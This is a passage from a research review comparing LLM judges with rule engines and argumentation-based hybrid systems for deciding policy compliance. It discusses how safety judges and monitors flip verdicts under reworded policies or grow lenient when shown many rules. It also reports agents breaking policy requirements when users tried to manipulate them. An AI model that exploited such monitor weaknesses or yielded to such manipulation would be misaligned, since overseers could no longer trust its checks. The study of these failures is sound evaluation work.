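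In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 scenarios about an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues then ran the seven failed scenarios ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. These answers would have received a perfect score on a consistency check that only compared repeated runs. A more detailed prompt reduced wrong rejections of applications from seven to four but caused 20 wrong approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

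By April, the error rate on the spacecraft scenarios had fallen to 1.5%, under the same model name and without any announced update. In the same period, GPT-5.4 improved from 96.6% to 100% on scenarios about construction insurance. Simpson and colleagues treat these silent changes as a problem in themselves, because a company that tests a judge in March cannot assume that it has the same judge in April. The concern is fair even when the changes are improvements, because two customers with identical cases could get different verdicts a few weeks apart under the same policy.

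The Aethis engine answered all 225 scenarios correctly, but the expected answers came from the same formal rules the engine was executing, so this is weak evidence that it interpreted the statutes correctly. On 20 harder insurance cases, the engine and one configuration of GPT-5.4 made no mistakes, while three other model configurations each missed the same case.

A test on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks, is more informative. The engine was significantly more accurate on these cases than each of three frontier models, and it led the Anthropic models by up to 41 percentage points on one of the tasks that combine several conditions. Part of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from that model's sensitivity to prompt format.

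According to Simpson and colleagues, a separate engine moves the uncertainty from each decision to the writing of the rules, where experts can review it. This is true of uncertainty about what the policy means, but uncertainty about the facts remains in each decision because a model still has to read each new case.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports leaving computation to the program whenever the rules are explicit, because it takes almost no resources and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model does it better. A model should draft the rules, because experts can correct a draft much faster than they can write one, and should also generate test cases to expose missing exceptions. The policy's owner should approve the rules before anyone uses them. For each case, the model should establish the facts and propose how to apply open-textured terms, and the program should derive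 the attacks from the approved rules.

Better models weaken the accuracy case for a separate program. SCOPE's advantage shrank as the underlying model improved, and most of the failures on exception chains vanished within weeks. A sceptic can add that the hybrid is weakest at translation, which a model performs. Translating a policy with three levels of exceptions requires understanding how the exceptions work, and a model that can do that can probably compute the verdict too.

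That argument is strongest for short policies, where the computation is easy and translation can only lose information. It is weaker for long policies, because a model that translates forty clauses correctly one at a time, with a person checking each, may still overlook one when it judges a whole case in a single pass. Better models should also improve the hybrid, as An and colleagues expect, because they will make fewer translation mistakes.

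Making a model more accurate also doesn't give it a fixed version of the rules that people can approve once and that stays the same until somebody edits it. An organisation with a very accurate LLM judge could still run the program alongside it and have a person review every case where they disagree. If most disagreements come from errors in the rules, the organisation can correct the rules. If disagreements are rare, it may decide that the program is no longer worth maintaining.

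## Do hybrid systems reach better verdicts?

An organisation deciding whether to maintain a separate program needs to know whether it makes verdicts more accurate. Rule engines like ARc start from a policy that somebody has translated into rules. Most experiments that combine formal argumentation with language models use a looser design. The model writes the arguments in prose and scores them, and a program does only the final calculation.

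### The ArgLLM pipeline

The model for much of this work is ArgLLM, short for "argumentative LLM", from Francesca Toni's group. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a pipeline with four steps:

1. Generate arguments. The model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it. At depth two, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes six in all.
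2. Score them. In a separate prompt, the model estimates how likely each argument is to be valid, and this becomes its base score. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate.
3. Compute the claim's final strength with a gradual semantics, which is DF-QuAD in the main experiments.
4. Apply a threshold. A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true.

In one example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument scored at 0.85 and an opposing argument scored at 0.70, and its final strength is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, those two arguments would raise a claim from a neutral 0.5 only to 0.575, so the model must have started this one at about 0.7. Most of the final strength therefore came from the score the model gave the claim before the arguments were counted. With a neutral start and only two arguments, the verdict depends only on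 which argument has the higher score.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets of 500 claims each, one about common misconceptions, one based on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and one about medicine. They also tested GPT-4o on the medical claims. The table shows accuracy averaged over these 22 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy |
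|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason first (chain of thought) | 68.9% |
| Asking directly | 67.3% |
| Asking for a confidence score | 66.4% |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, depth one / two | 66.7% / 66.0% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth one / two | 61.0% / 62.2% |

ArgLLM with an estimated starting score was about as accurate as asking the model for its confidence directly, so the arguments hardly improved on the initial estimate. Without that estimate, accuracy fell by four to six points. Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLM's accuracy as comparable to that of the other methods, with the added benefit that its arguments determine the verdict. This is fair for the version with an estimated starting score. The models are old, but newer experiments show the same dependence on the starting score.

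Better scoring of the arguments is one possible remedy. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways to get scores from fairly small models and found that simply asking the model for a number worked best overall. This method had a statistically significant advantage in 44 comparisons, against 24 for the next-best method.

Training the scorer worked better. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used the errors in DF-QuAD's final verdicts to train Qwen3-8B to score arguments. On 750 claims that could be true, false or uncertain, the graph was right 58.5% of the time before training, and the model was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly. After training, the graph reached 67.7% and the direct model 65.9%. On a second set of real-world claims, the best direct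 model was slightly more accurate than the graph, at 48.5% against 47.1%. The scorer used for the 67.7% result had also learned from arguments written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. The same training with Qwen's own arguments reached only 58.8%.

### ARGORA, ACAL and LLM-ASPIC+

ArgLLM uses one model to judge one claim. In ARGORA, three copies of a model act as experts who each propose an answer and argue for and against the proposals. A coordinating model scores the arguments, and a program computes which answer is strongest. The coordinator also judges the answers without seeing the argument graph, and this judgment can override the program's result under certain conditions.

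In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their hybrid system with GPT-4o-mini on seven benchmarks with 2,454 questions in total. Pooling their results gives an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 66.8% for a majority vote over three separate answers to a similar prompt. Half of the difference comes from TruthfulQA alone. On six of the seven benchmarks, the calculation changed more of the initially favoured answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The override produced a net gain of only about two questions.

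However, the majority vote was a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues matched the number of votes to the number of experts, but ARGORA also generates and scores supporting and attacking arguments. They also turned off the model's random sampling, so the three votes would seldom have differed.

ACAL is a version of ArgLLM for legal questions. It picks suitable agents from ten legal roles, such as prosecutor and public defender, and gives them relevant legal texts. When two opposing arguments have similar scores, a language model decides which is stronger and the program adjusts both scores. If the claim's final strength is between 0.49 and 0.51, another model decides the case independently.

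*Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called ACAL on two tasks from LegalBench. One is to decide whether a statement is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ACAL was right 74.5% of the time, the same as an ordinary debate between three agents. With the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACAL was right 76.7% of the time and the debate 77.6%.

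A plain ArgLLM design with quadratic energy semantics scored 64.9% on the hearsay task with the smaller model, worse than a prompt with a few worked examples (69.2%). Having a model compare the closely matched arguments raised the design's score to 72.8%. Most of ACAL's improvement therefore came from extra judgments by a language model. On the other task, recognising stories that raise questions about the courts, ACAL led the best simpler method by half a point. It had that lead at only one of the five score-adjustment sizes that Cao and colleagues tried.

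LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, is closer to the rule-based systems. According to Han and colleagues, it extracts preferences between rules, computes the grounded extension and uses the result to guide a language model, which gives the final answer. That answer can therefore differ from what the program accepted. The test set for LLM-ASPIC+, *BoardgameQA* (2023), consists of reasoning problems with contradictory information, where a preference for one source over another settles the conflict. These problems are much more like a policy with priorities than trivia questions are.

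### A test on six debate datasets

In November 2026, Han and colleagues published a broader comparison on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real discussions. Each system read the transcript with any announcement of the result removed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off, wrote the arguments and answered the questions directly as a baseline. The other direct baseline was Perplexity Decider, a decision model that scores fixed options without generating text.

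Their own method, Qnt-Arg, changes ArgLLM in three ways. It writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the discussion. It scores an argument separately from the strength of its link to the statement it supports or attacks. It also sets the claim's initial score to the decision model's score instead of 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with both argument methods at depth two.

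| Dataset (cases) | What the correct answer records | DeepSeek asked directly | Decision model | ArgLLM | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView (498) | whether a reply changed the original poster's mind | 68.47 | 70.28 | 61.24 | 70.88 |
| DebateArt (94) | whether the "pro" side won an online debate | 70.21 | 77.66 | 63.83 | 76.60 |
| CEDAR (489) | whether the affirmative side won a Chinese debate | 58.28 | 66.46 | 51.74 | 67.89 |
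| IQ2 (105) | which side gained more audience support | 59.05 | 60.00 | 48.57 | 60.00 |
| Supreme Court (500) | whether the petitioner won | 77.00 | 76.60 | 65.20 | 81.00 |
| Wikipedia deletion (500) | whether editors kept, deleted, merged or redirected a page | 97.40 | 97.80 | 83.60 | 97.80 |
| All (2,186) | – | 74.38 | 76.99 | 64.64 | 78.41 |

ArgLLM scored almost ten points lower than DeepSeek did when asked directly, and it did worse on every dataset. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because Han and colleagues gave ArgLLM a neutral start, which was the weaker version in the original experiments. Increasing the depth from one to two lowered ArgLLM's accuracy by about a point.

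Qnt-Arg beat the decision model by 1.42 points, or 31 cases. Of these, 22 came from the Supreme Court dataset, where a majority vote over five DeepSeek answers scored even higher, at 83.60%. Over all six datasets, the majority vote scored 76.44%.

Han and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The sequence below starts from ArgLLM and adds the parts one at a time.

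| Version at depth two | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.64% |
| Arguments from the speakers' viewpoints, neutral start | 72.37% |
| Separate scores for arguments and links | 74.75% |
| Start from DeepSeek's own estimate | 75.30% |
| Start from the decision model's score instead | 78.41% |

The biggest improvement came from basing the arguments on what the speakers had said. Even so, a graph with a neutral starting score was only about as accurate as asking DeepSeek directly. When DeepSeek also supplied the starting score, the method was less accurate than combining five DeepSeek votes. Qnt-Arg was the most accurate only when a second model supplied the starting score.

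The graph was still of some use. Han and colleagues averaged the two models' direct scores, and the result was less accurate than Qnt-Arg, so the method does more than pool two opinions. They also gave DeepSeek the complete graph, with all its scores and the decision model's starting score, and asked it for a verdict. DeepSeek was right 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% when a program ran the semantics on the same graph.

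That is good evidence for computing the outcome rather than asking a model to infer it from the graph. However, DeepSeek as judge also did worse than the decision model alone, even though it was given that model's score. The program may have done better partly because it always starts from this score, whereas DeepSeek could ignore it. A judge with extended reasoning might have used the graph better.

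The effect also depended on the decision model's confidence. In the roughly 1,270 cases where confidence was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. In the remaining 900 or so, it had a net gain of 39 correct answers. Keeping the direct verdict whenever confidence was at least 0.8 would have raised overall accuracy to about 78.8% and avoided building a graph for more than half of the cases. That rule would need testing on new data, since the cut-off comes from the same results.

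### Predicting persuasion and judging correctness

More than half of the 2,186 questions are about who won a debate or changed somebody's mind. For IQ2, the right answer is whichever side gained more audience support, even if its arguments were worse. A system that answers such questions well is good at predicting persuasion, which is a different skill from judging whether an argument is correct.

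In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the motion was that competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs, and the side in favour gained 19 percentage points of support. The decision model scored that outcome at only 0.385. Two of the generated rebuttals cast doubt on whether the opposing side's emotional anecdotes proved their causal claims or would win over undecided voters. Including these rebuttals raised the final score from 0.492 to 0.526, which made the prediction right. The doubt about undecided voters helped predict the vote, but it has no bearing on whether sports should accept the drugs.

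In safety adjudication, skill at predicting audience votes can conflict with skill at applying policy. Suppose the assistant's defender in the fraud-hold case gives a moving account of the customer's distress. That account should affect a prediction of how an audience will vote, but not a decision about whether the assistant followed the policy. A developer who chose a judge for its accuracy on audience votes could therefore favour one that responds to things a compliance judge should disregard.

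The same point also limits what can be concluded from ArgLLM's poor results. ArgLLM prompts a model to judge whether each argument is valid, and a valid argument can fail to persuade an audience. ArgLLM might therefore be better at judging compliance than at predicting debate outcomes, but these data aren't enough to tell.

Two of the datasets are closer to adjudication. The Supreme Court applies law to facts, although predicting its decisions can also involve guessing how particular justices will vote. Much like the parties in a compliance case, Wikipedia editors argue about whether a page meets the site's written standards. On that dataset, asking a model directly gave the right answer more than 97% of the time, which left little room for a graph to improve accuracy. Editors usually state whether they want to keep or delete the page, so a model could probably do well just by counting their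 opinions.

### Checking facts against retrieved evidence

Han and colleagues' second set of experiments measures correctness more directly, because its labels record whether evidence supports a claim. The systems receive five or ten passages, some of which may contradict each other.

Their method for this task, Qlt-Arg, treats each passage as an argument. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and a program computes the grounded extension. DeepSeek then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones, and gives the verdict. A filtered version uses this step only if the program rejected at least one passage. Otherwise, it uses DeepSeek's ordinary answer from the evidence. ArgRAG, an earlier method, instead computes the verdict itself with quadratic energy semantics. The table shows accuracy with ten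 passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek with the passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Decision model (Jev) with the passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qlt-Arg on every case | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

Filtered Qlt-Arg beat DeepSeek on all three datasets, with both five and ten passages, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. It beat the decision model in four of the six comparisons and lost the other two. ArgRAG did worse than DeepSeek in all six. On these tasks, formal semantics slightly improved a language model's verdicts when it informed them, but replacing those verdicts with it made the results worse. This is the reverse of the result on the debate datasets.

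The graph often added no information, because with ten passages the program accepted every passage in 73% of CONFACT cases, 82% of AVeriTeC cases and 93.5% of DeepFact-Bench cases. On CONFACT, giving DeepSeek the list of accepted passages without the credibility scores lowered its accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%, while giving it both raised accuracy to 80.33%. Without the scores, a model may rely too heavily on a passage's "rejected" label when the difference in credibility was small.

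### CourtGuard, a policy debate without a graph

None of these systems debates compliance with a written safety policy. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) does, but without formal semantics, which makes it a useful comparison. It retrieves the policy passages most relevant to a chatbot's response. One agent argues that the response is dangerous or breaks the policy, and another defends it, usually for two rounds. A judge then rates the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe.

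They tested it on samples from eight safety benchmarks, with 1,820 items in total. The table gives averages over the eight.

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B, two rounds | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Single reasoning judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Single reasoning judge, Llama-3-70B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Several agents voting, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
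| WildGuard, a trained classifier | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| LlamaGuard 4, a trained classifier | 0.77 | 0.75 |

CourtGuard has the highest averages, but it is only two points more accurate than a single judge using the same model with GPT-OSS, and no more accurate with Llama. The wording of the prompt made a much bigger difference. A single Llama judge had an accuracy of 0.86 with the reasoning prompt and 0.63 with a simpler one.

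The policy text also seems to matter more than the debate. In another test on three of the larger benchmarks, Suleymanov and colleagues compared a baseline without retrieval, a debate that could cite one policy, and a debate that could cite two. The one-policy debate was less accurate than the baseline on two of the three benchmarks with Llama, but more accurate on all three with GPT-OSS, by up to 2.3 points. Adding the second policy raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.2 points across the two models.

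Most of these benchmarks have labels for general harmfulness, so a judge can do well without reading any policy. A test on Wikipedia vandalism is more relevant to compliance, because Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's own rules. CourtGuard judged 90 of 100 edits correctly, as did gpt-oss-safeguard in a single pass, while the ordinary GPT-OSS model got 86 right. A legal expert also agreed with 93.9% of CourtGuard's verdicts on 33 privacy and copyright cases. The expert reviewed CourtGuard's verdict and reasoning rather than deciding the cases independently, which probably made agreement more likely.

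### Costs, and the comparison nobody has run

The gain in accuracy has to be large enough to justify the extra computation. ArgLLM at depth two needs twelve calls to a model, six to write the arguments and six to score them, while a direct answer needs one. For a debate with four speakers, Qnt-Arg at depth two needs 37 calls if each score takes its own call. At depth one it needs 13, and its accuracy is 78.32%, compared with 78.41% at depth two, a difference of two cases in 2,186. CourtGuard needs five calls for its two rounds, plus the retrieval. This much computation would be hard to accept in a classifier that checks every action of a coding agent.

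Reserving extra computation for difficult cases reduces the total needed. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a single judge that takes its policies at run time and decides, for each policy, whether to write out its reasoning. Its test on unfamiliar policies has so far used synthetic ones. The Qnt-Arg results suggest using argument graphs selectively too, since the graphs helped when the direct model's confidence was low and did slight harm when it was high.

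The gains from formal argumentation in these experiments are mostly one to three points, less than the effect of changing the prompt or the model. The weakest results came from systems that generated their own arguments and scored them without training. These results are weak evidence against a solver that applies approved policy rules, because the rules already establish, for example, that a supervisor's approval defeats a fraud hold, and nobody has to estimate how convincing the approval is.

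None of these studies compares an LLM judge with a solver on the same debates about a written policy. CourtGuard uses a written policy and a debate but no solver. Han and colleagues compare a judge with a solver on the same graphs, but their cases include no written policy. Simpson and colleagues compare a rule engine with language models on rules with exceptions, but without a debate.

A fair experiment would use one current model throughout and a policy with nested exceptions, and the policy's owners would label the cases before seeing any system's answer. It would compare four methods with the same computing budget:

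- a single judge that reads the policy and reasons at length
- a majority vote over several such judges
- a debate that an LLM judge decides
- the same debate, with a model extracting the facts and a solver applying approved rules

The last two methods would use the same transcripts, so any difference between them would come from how the system reaches a verdict, not from what the debaters said. The experimenters should also report separate results for cases with no exception, one exception and an exception to an exception. If the solver helps only with the last group, a company could use it for those cases and use a single judge for the rest.

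## Are the verdicts more consistent?

A hybrid system that is only a point or two more accurate than an LLM judge might still be worth running if its verdicts were more consistent across repeated runs, different wordings of a policy, or the rules within a policy.

### Ten runs on the same contracts

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating guidelines. The evaluation applied 95 guidelines to each of five real contracts, for a total of 475 decisions, and the company's reviewers produced or verified the correct answers.

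A language model first turns each guideline into a Boolean formula, which combines yes-or-no conditions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). One formula detects definitions of confidential information that are too broad:

too broad = (covers written information ∧ ¬marking required) ∨ (covers spoken information ∧ ¬written confirmation required) ∨ marking waived

Each condition has its own question, such as whether the definition covers information disclosed orally. For each contract, GPT-4.1 uses the relevant clauses to answer the questions, and a solver called Z3 evaluates the formula.

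Malik and colleagues ran PolicyGuard and four ordinary prompts ten times each, with the model's sampling randomness turned off. For each ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 received a guideline and the whole contract and had to give a verdict. The last row of the table shows how a program that always answered "compliant" would score.

| Method | Right in an average run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
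| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Direct prompt | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Chain of thought | 75.5% | 66.6% |
| Legal reasoning framework | 73.5% | 64.7% |
| Legal syllogism | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Always "compliant" | 86.5% | 86.5% |

PolicyGuard's score fell by 1.3 points when a decision counted as correct only if it was right every time, and the prompts' scores fell by about 7 to 9. These figures mean little alone because only 64 of the 475 decisions are violations. A program that never finds a violation (last row) beats all four prompts and is perfectly consistent. (Malik and colleagues write that roughly 70% of the decisions are compliant, which doesn't fit their figure of 86.5%.) F1 for detecting violations is more informative. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, while the prompts scored 42 to 43, mainly because they raised many false alarms.

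The prompts were also a weak baseline. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the prompts were zero-shot, with no worked examples. Malik and colleagues chose zero-shot prompts because company guidelines change too often for anyone to label examples for each one. They also compared PolicyGuard with Claude Cowork, a general-purpose workspace for documents, on a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts. PolicyGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87.1% of the time, and Cowork with the newer Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time. They did not report repeated runs for Cowork, so the study doesn't show how consistent a stronger judge's verdicts would be.

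### Where the stability comes from

Part of PolicyGuard's advantage comes from clearer rules. Before writing a formula, the system restates the guideline to describe the effect to look for rather than one particular wording. When Malik and colleagues added these restated rules to the direct prompt, its accuracy in an average run rose from 76.1% to 84.4%, and its loss over ten runs shrank from 7.0 points to 5.1. The restated rules alone closed nearly half of the accuracy gap between the direct prompt and PolicyGuard, without a solver.

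The rest of the improvement comes from asking narrow questions and having a solver combine the answers. No test measures the effect of each step separately. A useful test would give a language model the answers to the narrow questions and ask it for the verdict.

A solver doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. If a verdict depends on five answers and each changes in 1% of runs, the verdict can change in almost 5% of runs. PolicyGuard gave identical verdicts in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions, so GPT-4.1 must have answered the narrow questions very consistently, at least where the answers affected the verdict.

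PolicyGuard contains no arguments, attacks or argumentation semantics. Its results therefore support explicit rules and narrow questions, and they say little about argumentation in particular. For a policy whose exceptions form a simple hierarchy, the two approaches are equivalent. One formula gives the same verdict as grounded semantics for all 16 combinations of the four facts in the fraud-hold case:

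violation = disclosed ∧ ¬(verified ∧ ¬(hold ∧ ¬approved))

An argument graph can't be more consistent than this formula, but it may have other advantages. An author can add an exception without rewriting the formula, and the graph can represent conflicts that the formula can't, such as two contradictory records of the supervisor's decision.

### The same policy in different words

Weng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges change their verdicts when only the wording of a policy changes. The judges read a policy of six rules and logs of AI agents' actions from two safety benchmarks. Three kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning the same, and three people checked each rewrite. For example, one rule forbids an agent to share private information without verified authorization. One rewrite puts the exception first: sharing is acceptable with verified authorization, and otherwise it is a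 violation.

The middle columns of the table show the percentage of verdicts that each rewrite flipped, after subtracting the disagreement between identical runs. A negative number means the rewrite flipped fewer verdicts than running the judge again without changes.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Changed grammar | Synonyms | Moved exception | Share of all flips that were "unreasonable" |
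|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 31% |

Moving the exception had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1% for moved exceptions as their headline figure, although Gemini's 10.4% for changed grammar is higher. In data they collected later, DeepSeek's figure stayed above 9%, while Gemini's fell to about 2%. The effect of moving an exception therefore looks more reliable, and it matters most for policies with several layers of exceptions.

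In one case, an agent had written a blog post based on a page from a public health website. DeepSeek rated this safe under the original policy and when the rules were put in the passive voice. When the rules were reworded with synonyms or an exception was moved, it rated the post unsafe because the agent had not checked the copyright. These two changes altered both the verdict and the issue that decided it.

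Some flips may have been reasonable. In Weng and colleagues' example of a synonym rewrite, "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent". In the fraud-hold case, a supervisor's approval is a form of authorization, but it isn't the customer's consent.

The judges did respond properly to real changes in the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four smaller judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and all but one of those verdicts went from unsafe to safe. For every judge, the real change had at least three times the effect of any cosmetic one, so Weng and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

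The last column gives the percentage of all flips, including those caused by rerun noise, that Weng and colleagues call unreasonable. A flip is unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite and concerns a clear case, meaning one on which a strict and a lenient human label agree. Three of the five rewrites in the main test were equivalent, and half the cases labelled for clarity were clear, so about 30% of flips would count as unreasonable even if they were spread randomly across rewrites and cases.

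Equivalent rewrites caused no more flips in the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, than rerunning it did, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable. The most likely explanation is that its verdicts vary between runs regardless of wording, and that this variation affects clear cases about as often as ambiguous ones.

Voting can reduce such noise without any formal rules. If three judges each flip independently on 5% of clear cases, Weng and colleagues' bound implies that their majority verdict flips on at most

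3 × 0.05² = 0.75%

of them. Independence is a strong assumption, but the judges did mostly flip on different cases. For any pair of judges, the cases on which both flipped made up less than a fifth of the cases on which either did.

None of the hybrid systems has been through this rewording test. A hybrid should have an advantage, because an edit to the policy's prose changes nothing until somebody translates the policy again. The new translation may differ from the old one even if the meaning is the same, but a program can compare the two sets of rules. For the fraud-hold policy, it would compute the verdict under each set for all 16 combinations of facts and list the combinations where the verdicts differ. The policy's owner could then decide whether each difference was intended, whereas a company that gives the prose directly to an LLM judge gets no such warning.

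### Rules judged together and separately

An LLM judge can also interpret a rule differently depending on the other rules around it. In Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, the evidence comes from six judges, 500 conversations and a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 rules. Each judge decided whether a conversation broke the whole set of rules, and in separate calls whether it broke each rule. The possible answers were yes (1), unsure (½) and no (0). A judge was inconsistent if

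verdict on the whole set ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when they saw two rules, and in 40% to 80% when they saw all 57. Nearly all the significant shifts were towards leniency when the judge saw the full set. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant recommended trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it saw all the rules. With the full set, all six judges were also more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals the model wasn't given.

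It is unclear which verdict is right. Some of the largest shifts concerned stylistic rules such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", and a judge that sees only such a rule may apply it too strictly. Errors also accumulate when any single violation counts against the whole conversation. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule, 57 separate calls would produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations. Some of the growth with the number of rules could therefore come from false reports in the separate calls.

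Liao and colleagues also made the judges list a verdict for every rule before giving an overall verdict in the same answer. The overall verdict then almost always followed from the list, so the judges could combine their verdicts on the rules correctly. But those verdicts differed from the ones they gave when they saw each rule separately. A solver that only combined the verdicts from one such answer would therefore change very little. Any gain would have to come from asking about each rule separately, which doesn't require argumentation.

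Making the judges go through every rule reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Training was more effective. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdict match its separate findings, and its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.

They also had a program revise the rules without changing the judge. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent and made 4.0% inconsistent. Both revisions stated which rules took priority and when a rule did not apply. This is some of the best evidence here for writing down priorities and exceptions, as structured argumentation requires, although the judge still read them as prose.

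Answers to separate questions may also rest on different facts. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard has no shared record of facts for all its rules. A system with this design could treat a fraud hold as lifted under one rule and still in force under another. A formal rule base can avoid this by storing each fact once and using it for every rule, but a mistake about that fact would then affect every verdict that depends on it.

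### Checks in ordinary code

Many rules depend on facts that are already in a database, so no model has to establish them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies for three kinds of AI agent: an airline booking assistant, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. A language model had written the medical policy for the study. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 95% of those needed only simple checks. For example, before cancelling a ticket, a program can check that it belongs to the person asking.

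Without these checks, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their prompts contained the full policy. The highest figure came from tests in which users tried to manipulate the agent. With the checks, the figure was necessarily zero, because the program rejected every call that broke such a requirement. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, and the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agents find a permitted way to do the task.

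Code of this kind is perfectly consistent about the requirements it covers and is simpler than an argumentation framework, but it doesn't cover requirements about tone, invented information or common sense. The airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as an explicit request. Hong and colleagues mention a stricter version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply matches the word "compensation". A program can apply that rule the same way every time, but it would deny compensation to a passenger who wrote "you owe me for the hotel".

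### Mistakes that repeat

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. As the compensation rule shows, a fixed rule that misstates the policy gives the wrong verdict in every case it affects. PolicyGuard gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions. That verdict was right for 92.1% of decisions, so it was wrong for the other 4.9%, or about 23 decisions. These decisions account for roughly three quarters of PolicyGuard's errors in an average run.

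LLM judges also repeat their mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Simpson and colleagues' tests of nested exceptions. Rerunning either kind of system would therefore not reveal such errors.

Repeated mistakes are at least easier to correct when they come from an explicit rule, though somebody still has to notice them. One of PolicyGuard's questions asked whether a contract required marking information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". The guideline contained no such time limit, so the model could answer no even when the contract required marking. The developers changed the question but not the formula. In another case, a rule worked as written, but the company's lawyers decided that the clause it had flagged needed no action in that contract. They recorded an exception and kept the rule for future contracts.

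### Disagreement about what a rule means

The more serious objection concerns rules with several reasonable meanings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitutions for Claude. Five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, on universal equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

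He and colleagues also told each model to read the rules narrowly, keeping close to the text, or broadly, in line with their purpose. When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the model's verdict without either instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most leaned towards the narrow one for a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions. A company that doesn't specify how to read its policy therefore leaves the choice to the model, which may choose differently for different rules.

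Giving all five models the same method of interpretation usually reduced their disagreement on the five most disputed rules. An argumentation solver wouldn't have helped with interpretation, because it needs to be given the answer to "Does this response show a desire solely for humanity's benefit?" before it can combine that answer with other facts.

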